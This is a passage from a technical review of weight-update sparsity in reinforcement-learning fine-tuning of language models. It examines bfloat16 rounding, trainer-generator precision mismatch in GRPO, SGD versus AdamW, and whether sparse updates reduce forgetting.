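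However, PiSSA both selects the strongest directions and scales them by their singular values. *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) separates these effects by comparing PiSSA with OLoRA, which uses the same directions without the scaling. Its analysis shows that the scaling makes PiSSA's weight updates substantially larger than OLoRA's, so a PiSSA run can fail because its steps are too large. Lowering the learning rate during training also made PiSSA somewhat more stable.

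The opposite experiment gives mixed evidence. MiLoRA starts from a matrix's weakest singular directions, so it should suit reinforcement learning if reinforcement learning avoids the strongest ones. But in *Evaluating Parameter Efficient Methods for RLVR* (2025), MiLoRA also failed, and its final changes were concentrated in the strongest directions. The paper accepts the off-principal account and attributes the result to a mismatch between MiLoRA's starting point and its gradients. In ordinary full fine-tuning, however, it found changes spread evenly across all singular directions, as random changes would be. That is quite different from the concentration on principal directions attributed to supervised training, but it doesn't show that reinforcement learning avoids those directions.

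### A shared preference without rounding

Some evidence suggests that the starting model shapes training even when float32 weights record practically every change. Altaf fine-tuned small models in float32 and compared the 16 strongest directions of each weight change. On a scale where identical directions score 1 and random ones score 0.02 to 0.04, two supervised or plain-text runs on the same kind of data scored 0.26 to 0.51. Runs on quite different data, such as instructions and Python code, still scored 0.12 to 0.22, and two DPO runs scored 0.28.

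Rounding can't explain these overlaps, since nearly every weight changed in each run. The overlaps fit the general idea in Gate II that the pretrained model influences where training goes. But they also appear in supervised training, so they don't point to a preference specific to reinforcement learning. Also, none of the runs used verifiable rewards.

The corresponding test for RLVR would need several runs from the same model on different data, plus supervised runs stopped at the same distance from that model for comparison. Researchers would save the float32 master weights and compare the sizes and directions of the changes among weights of equal magnitude. This comparison could show whether principal weights really move less in reinforcement learning or only appear to. Hu and colleagues, who adopt the Three-Gate Theory without testing it, already had some of the master weights needed.

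## Do the changes that bfloat16 hides matter to what the model does?

The changes that bfloat16 hides don't matter to a finished model that runs from bfloat16 weights, because that model doesn't contain them. They can matter a great deal during training, when float32 weights accumulate small updates until they are large enough to change the bfloat16 value. If the optimizer discards those updates, training can fail. Training can also fail when two parts of the system calculate at different precisions, which is a separate problem with similar symptoms.

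### The finished model

A model run from a bfloat16 file uses only the weights in that file. If 80% of them are the same as before training, every difference in the model's answers comes from the other 20%. The answers rewarded during training were also produced without the hidden changes, since mixed-precision training samples answers from the rounded copy of the weights. In this sense the Illinois group was right that a minority of weights accounts for the new behaviour, but it doesn't follow that training selected those weights.

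The stored differences also keep more of the float32 change than their number suggests. A weight that crosses the edge of its rounding cell jumps by a full spacing, which is often further than the float32 weight has moved, and this partly makes up for the weights that don't change at all. In the random-movement model used earlier, a run that leaves 75% of the weights unchanged still keeps a little over half of the float32 change, measured along its original direction. (This is an illustration, not a published result.)

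Running the finished model at higher precision doesn't restore the rest of the hidden changes. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B in three formats. With answers of up to 8,000 tokens (words or parts of words), it scored 50.4% on the AMC 2023 competition problems in bfloat16, 50.6% in FP16 and 51.5% in float32. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, with answers of up to 32,000 tokens, the scores in the same order were 29.9%, 30.9% and 28.4%. The finer formats made the calculations more exact, but they couldn't restore any hidden changes because the developers had published the weights in bfloat16.

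A direct test would be to score a run's float32 master weights and their bfloat16 copy on the same questions. Shenfeld's team found that a float32 training run performed the same as its bfloat16 counterpart, which suggests that the difference would be small.

### Updates lost during training

A small experiment shows what can happen when training loses the hidden part of the weight changes at every step. Hugging Face, which maintains TRL, a widely used library for fine-tuning language models, describes it in *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026). The experiment trained Qwen3-0.6B with GRPO in runs of about 100 steps. The reward was minus the length of the answer, so the model only had to learn to stop at once.

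| Weights the optimizer updated | Trainer's calculations | Generator | Learning rate | Learned the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| float32 | bfloat16 | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁶ | yes |
| bfloat16 | bfloat16 | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁶ | no |
| bfloat16 | bfloat16 | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁵ | yes |
| float32 | float32 | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁶ | no |
| float32 | float32 | bfloat16 | 10⁻⁵ | yes |
| float32 | float32 | float32 | 10⁻⁶ | yes |
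| FP16 | FP16 | FP16 | 10⁻⁶ | yes |

(The generator is the separate program that writes the answers.)

The first two rows differ only in the precision of the weights the optimizer updated. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model learned the task with float32 weights but not with pure bfloat16 weights. This is the best evidence in the experiment that small updates matter even when each one is at first too small to show up in bfloat16.

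A higher learning rate helped because it made the steps larger. In the float32 runs, the first step at 10⁻⁶ changed 0.96% of the bfloat16 values, about 7.2 million weights. Adam's first step is full-sized, so in pure bfloat16 training at this rate, roughly 99% of the weights would be too large for such a step to change, however long training lasted. A full-sized step at 10⁻⁵ could change about ten times as many weights as one at 10⁻⁶. Shiromani's pure bfloat16 runs showed the same pattern.

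A model can learn while very few stored values change at each step, provided the other updates still accumulate somewhere. Hugging Face cites the 0.96% figure as evidence that lost updates are a separate cause of failure, but that figure comes from runs with float32 weights, and the model learned the task in one of them.

The FP16 run is harder to interpret. If it had no float32 master copy, it lost updates too, but FP16's finer spacing would have let a full-sized step change about eight times as many weights as in bfloat16. The task is also far easier than mathematics or coding. The table shows that pure bfloat16 training can stall at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, but it doesn't establish a general limit.

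### When the trainer and the generator disagree

The run in the fourth row failed even though it kept its small updates. The optimizer stored the weights in float32. But the trainer also computed in float32 while the generator used bfloat16, so the two programs gave slightly different probabilities for the same answer.

GRPO is sensitive to such differences because its loss contains a ratio for every token:

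r = (probability in the trainer) / (probability in the generator) = e^(α + β)

Here α is the real change in the model since it wrote the answer, and β is the difference caused by precision. GRPO normally stops making a token more likely once r exceeds 1.2, and stops making it less likely once r falls below 0.8. Suppose the model hasn't changed, so α is 0, but β is 0.25. Then r is 1.28. If the answer was good, the program treats the token as already 28% more likely and gives it no gradient. Hugging Face calls this "phantom clipping".

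At the third step, the trainer clipped 13.5% of the tokens in the mismatched run, compared with 1.0% when both programs calculated in bfloat16. In separate tests, training succeeded when the trainer kept its float32 gradient but used a ratio from an extra bfloat16 calculation, and when the team left the mismatch in place but widened the clipping limits so far that they never applied. The second result suggests that clipping caused the failure, because the distorted ratios did little harm without it. Supervised fine-tuning doesn't use this ratio, so it should not fail in this way.

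Hidden weight changes may still have contributed to the mismatch. At the start, the master weights and their bfloat16 copies should be identical, so β can only come from rounding in the calculations. Its standard deviation was 0.043 at that point and had grown to 0.244 by step 50, although the model had hardly improved. Hugging Face suggests that the master weights had drifted away from the values bfloat16 can store, which would mean the hidden changes were affecting the model's probabilities. That is plausible, but β combines the effects of rounded weights and rounded calculations, and it can also grow when the model's output probabilities change. Rounding only the weights and then doing both calculations in float32 would separate the effects.

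Qi and colleagues found that the two programs can disagree even when both use bfloat16, because they carry out the same operations in different ways and round at different points. The differences add up over an answer. If each of 10,000 tokens has an independent error of about 0.01 in its log probability, the total is typically about 1, and the two programs then differ by a factor of 2.7 on the probability of the whole answer. Reinforcement learning needs the gradient

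E[R(y) ∇log π(y)], with y sampled from the trainer's model π

but the answers actually come from the generator, so the average is biased. There is also what the team calls a deployment gap, because training tunes the weights for one program and users run the model in another. Earlier corrections reweight the answers, which adds about 25% to the cost of training by the team's estimate and leaves the deployment gap in place.

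Their solution is to use FP16 in both programs. They report more stable training, faster learning and better results than with bfloat16 across several algorithms and model families. They attribute the improvement to the smaller mismatch, but FP16 also stores weights eight times more finely, so small updates reach the generator sooner. Nazemi's team closed the gap between bfloat16 and FP16 just by changing how the program rounded the weights, so some of the benefit of FP16 may come from small updates reaching the generator sooner.

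More precision doesn't always help, though. At 10⁻⁶, the Hugging Face run with float32 calculations in the trainer alone did worse than the run with bfloat16 calculations in both programs.

### Training only the weights that changed

If the hidden changes are unimportant, preventing most of them should not harm the model. Mukherjee and colleagues came close to testing this when they checked whether training only their subnetwork was enough. They first trained all of a model's weights and recorded which ones changed. They then trained the starting model again on the same data with the same settings, but set the gradient to zero for every weight outside the recorded set.

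| Test | Full training | Subnetwork only |
|---|---|---|
| DPO: LSAT, analytical reasoning | 21.3 | 24.8 |
| DPO: LSAT, logical reasoning | 53.1 | 54.7 |
| DPO: LogiQA | 43.5 | 45.5 |
| DPO: GPQA | 32.8 | 32.8 |
| DPO: MMLU Pro, mathematics | 50.8 | 51.6 |
| PRIME: MATH500 | 69.8 | 72.2 |

Training the subnetwork alone did at least as well as training the full model on every test, and with DPO it also gave a lower training loss, so updating the other weights clearly wasn't essential. But the improvements are too small to show that freezing those weights helps. MATH500 has 500 problems, so 2.4 points is 12 problems, and chance could easily produce a difference that large between two runs.

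This result doesn't distinguish a real subnetwork from a rounding effect. In a mixed-precision run, most of the weights outside the recorded set also changed in float32, but those changes rarely reached the bfloat16 copy used to generate the answers. Freezing those weights therefore barely changes that copy, and we should expect similar accuracy under either explanation. To show that these particular weights are special, the experiment would need to compare them with a different set of the same size and with similar weight magnitudes.

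#### How similar were the two models?

At a tolerance of 10⁻⁵, the two trained models matched in 94.0% of weights for DPO and 90.5% for PRIME. Most of these matches were guaranteed, because full training had also left the frozen weights at their starting values.

The public models indicate roughly how many matches were guaranteed. At the same tolerance, 81.4% of Tulu 3 8B's weights match before and after DPO, and 77.0% of Eurus 2's match before and after PRIME. If the experiment's own runs were about as sparse, roughly 68% of the trained weights ended at the same value in the DPO experiment and 59% in the PRIME experiment. That is still considerable agreement, but some was likely because the two runs in each experiment shared their data and settings.

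The 100% match at a tolerance of 10⁻⁴ means little if the untrained model would match almost as well, and a rough estimate suggests that it would. The DPO experiment used the same data and learning rate as the public Tulu model. Applied to that model's sparsity, the random-movement estimate gives a typical movement of about 2 × 10⁻⁵ per weight, a fifth of the tolerance. With movements of that size, the untrained model would match the fully trained one in about 99.9% of weights.

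PRIME trains for about 3,500 steps (15 passes over roughly 15,000 problems in batches of 64). At a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, random movement over that many steps is about 3 × 10⁻⁵, and the untrained model would match in about 99% of weights. These figures are illustrations, not published results, and they would be too high if some weights moved much further than the rest. A match of 100% is therefore at most about one percentage point higher than the untrained model's.

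### Plain gradient descent and the 0.02% figure

Mukherjee and colleagues reported a far more extreme case in *Do We Need Adam?*, where they replaced AdamW with plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD). The table gives average scores on six benchmarks, with answers limited to 3,000 tokens. RMSProp is roughly Adam without the running average of gradients.

| Optimizer | Qwen3-8B score | Weights changed | Qwen3-1.7B score | Weights changed |
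|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW | 55.6 | 8.7% | 46.0 | 8.9% |
| RMSProp | 57.5 | 13.5% | 46.8 | 13.6% |
| SGD with momentum | 47.1 | 0.01% | 48.9 | 0.06% |
| SGD | 55.8 | 0.01% | 48.6 | 0.06% |

The abstract's figure of under 0.02% applies only to the sparsest runs, and in other runs up to 0.46% of the weights changed. In a longer run of 500 steps on a changing set of puzzles, SGD changed 0.16% of the weights and AdamW 13.3%, and the SGD model scored 0.6 to 1.5 points lower. Small differences in score mean little here because some of the benchmarks have few problems. Each AIME competition has 30, so one more correct answer adds 3.3 points.

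#### Real sparsity or another threshold?

The runs used bfloat16 with float32 master weights, and the team again counted only changes larger than 10⁻⁵. The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for AdamW and usually 0.1 for SGD. Most of SGD's steps were still tiny because the gradients were so small.

The team's own measurements imply that SGD's typical steps are tiny, between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷. Adam in effect multiplies each gradient by η/√v, and in one run this factor was mostly between 1 and 10. With η = 10⁻⁶, typical gradients must have been between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶, and SGD multiplies them by only 0.1.

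The main runs lasted 270 steps. Even if every step were 10⁻⁷ in the same direction, a weight would move by only 2.7 × 10⁻⁵, and a weight of 0.01 needs 3.05 × 10⁻⁵ to change in bfloat16. Steps in random directions would add up to between about 2 × 10⁻⁷ and 2 × 10⁻⁶. Movements that small mostly change the stored values of weights below about 0.001, and those changes are themselves smaller than 10⁻⁵, so the count would ignore them. (These estimates are illustrations, not published results.)

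The 99.99% sparsity is therefore largely an effect of two thresholds. Rounding hides the movement of the larger weights, and the tolerance removes many of the changes that smaller weights do record. Mukherjee and colleagues accept the role of rounding. They write that gradients would be very unlikely to be sparse with unlimited precision, and that the sparsity comes from near-zero updates combined with rounding. They suggest that Adam enlarges small updates that rounding would otherwise erase. They don't report how many float32 weights changed.

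SGD moved most float32 weights far less than AdamW did, and more of its total movement was in the weights with the largest gradients. If the benchmarks ran on the same bfloat16 models, SGD matched AdamW while changing very few stored weights. The paper also reports that SGD's changes had a much lower effective rank, but that may follow from the sparsity. If 0.01% of the entries in a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix change, that is only about 1,700 entries, so the rank of the change can't exceed 41% of the maximum.

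If thresholds explain the sparsity, a higher learning rate should make many more weights count as changed. One can check this on Qwen3-8B, where SGD reached a similar reward at a rate of 1, ten times the usual rate.

#### Why plain gradient descent might be enough

Mukherjee and colleagues give two reasons why reinforcement learning may not need Adam. The first is that Adam rescales each weight's step using √v, which varied about 22 times less across weights in reinforcement learning than in supervised fine-tuning. But that figure compares absolute variation, which would also fall if all the gradients were smaller. Adam's effective learning rates still ranged over three orders of magnitude during reinforcement learning, so the rescaling was far from uniform.

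The other reason directly concerns the hidden changes. At step 50, the team compared the current gradient with the running average of earlier ones, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated directions. The similarity was 0.997 in supervised fine-tuning and −0.007 in reinforcement learning, with the same model, learning rate and batch size.

The measurement supports both the random-movement model for reinforcement learning and the earlier suggestion that steadier gradients help supervised training change more weights. However, it covers only one step of one run of each kind, and 0.997 is surprisingly high for gradients from small batches.

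### Does sparsity protect old skills?

Fine-tuning often makes a model worse at things it could already do. Reinforcement learning tends to cause less of this forgetting than supervised fine-tuning, and Mukherjee and colleagues suggested that this might be because it changes fewer weights. However, leaving more weights unchanged may not preserve the model's abilities, because its outputs depend on changed and unchanged weights together, and nearly every matrix contains some that changed.

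Shenfeld and colleagues looked for a measurement that predicts forgetting whichever training method produced the model. Their best candidate was

E[KL(π₀ ‖ π)], averaged over prompts from the new task

where π₀ is the original model and π the fine-tuned one. It measures how far the model's answers to the new task have moved, and needs no data from the old tasks.

They compared it with other measurements in a small image network. The new task was to tell even digits from odd ones, and the old skill was recognizing items of clothing. They trained the network with several methods and many learning rates, collecting about 500 results per method. R² is the share of the variation in forgetting that a fitted curve explains:

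| Measurement | R² |
|---|---|
| KL divergence, original to fine-tuned | 0.96 |
| KL divergence, fine-tuned to original | 0.93 |
| Weight change, weighted by Fisher information | 0.58 |
| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Sparsity of the weight change | no value |

KL divergence also predicted forgetting in the language models, though less closely, with an R² of 0.71.

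The conclusion that sparsity has no value rests on its disappearance in float32, which is weaker evidence than a measured correlation of zero. The team doesn't say whether the float32 models also performed the same on the old tasks. If they did, the result is direct evidence that sparsity doesn't protect old skills.

The experiments with different training data make a stronger case for KL divergence, because what the network learned to output mattered more than the algorithm. In the image task, the team worked out which correct labels would change the network's outputs least. Supervised training on those labels caused less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. Supervised training on the outputs of a network already trained with reinforcement learning gave the same balance of learning and forgetting as reinforcement learning.

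The language-model experiments support the same conclusion. On chemistry questions, Shenfeld and colleagues found that GRPO caused about as much forgetting as a method that samples answers from the current model and trains only on the correct ones. SimPO, which learned from a fixed set of right and wrong answers, behaved like supervised fine-tuning. Their SimPO weight changes were probably much less sparse than those in public SimPO models, which leave most weights unchanged, because they used 10 to 90 times the learning rate of the public Llama 3 8B Instruct version. The SimPO result is therefore probably not an example of a sparse method that forgets.

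Models with sparse weight changes may still forget less on average. A low learning rate leaves more stored weights unchanged and also keeps the model's answers closer to the original ones, so sparsity and reduced forgetting would tend to occur together even if sparsity did nothing to protect old skills.
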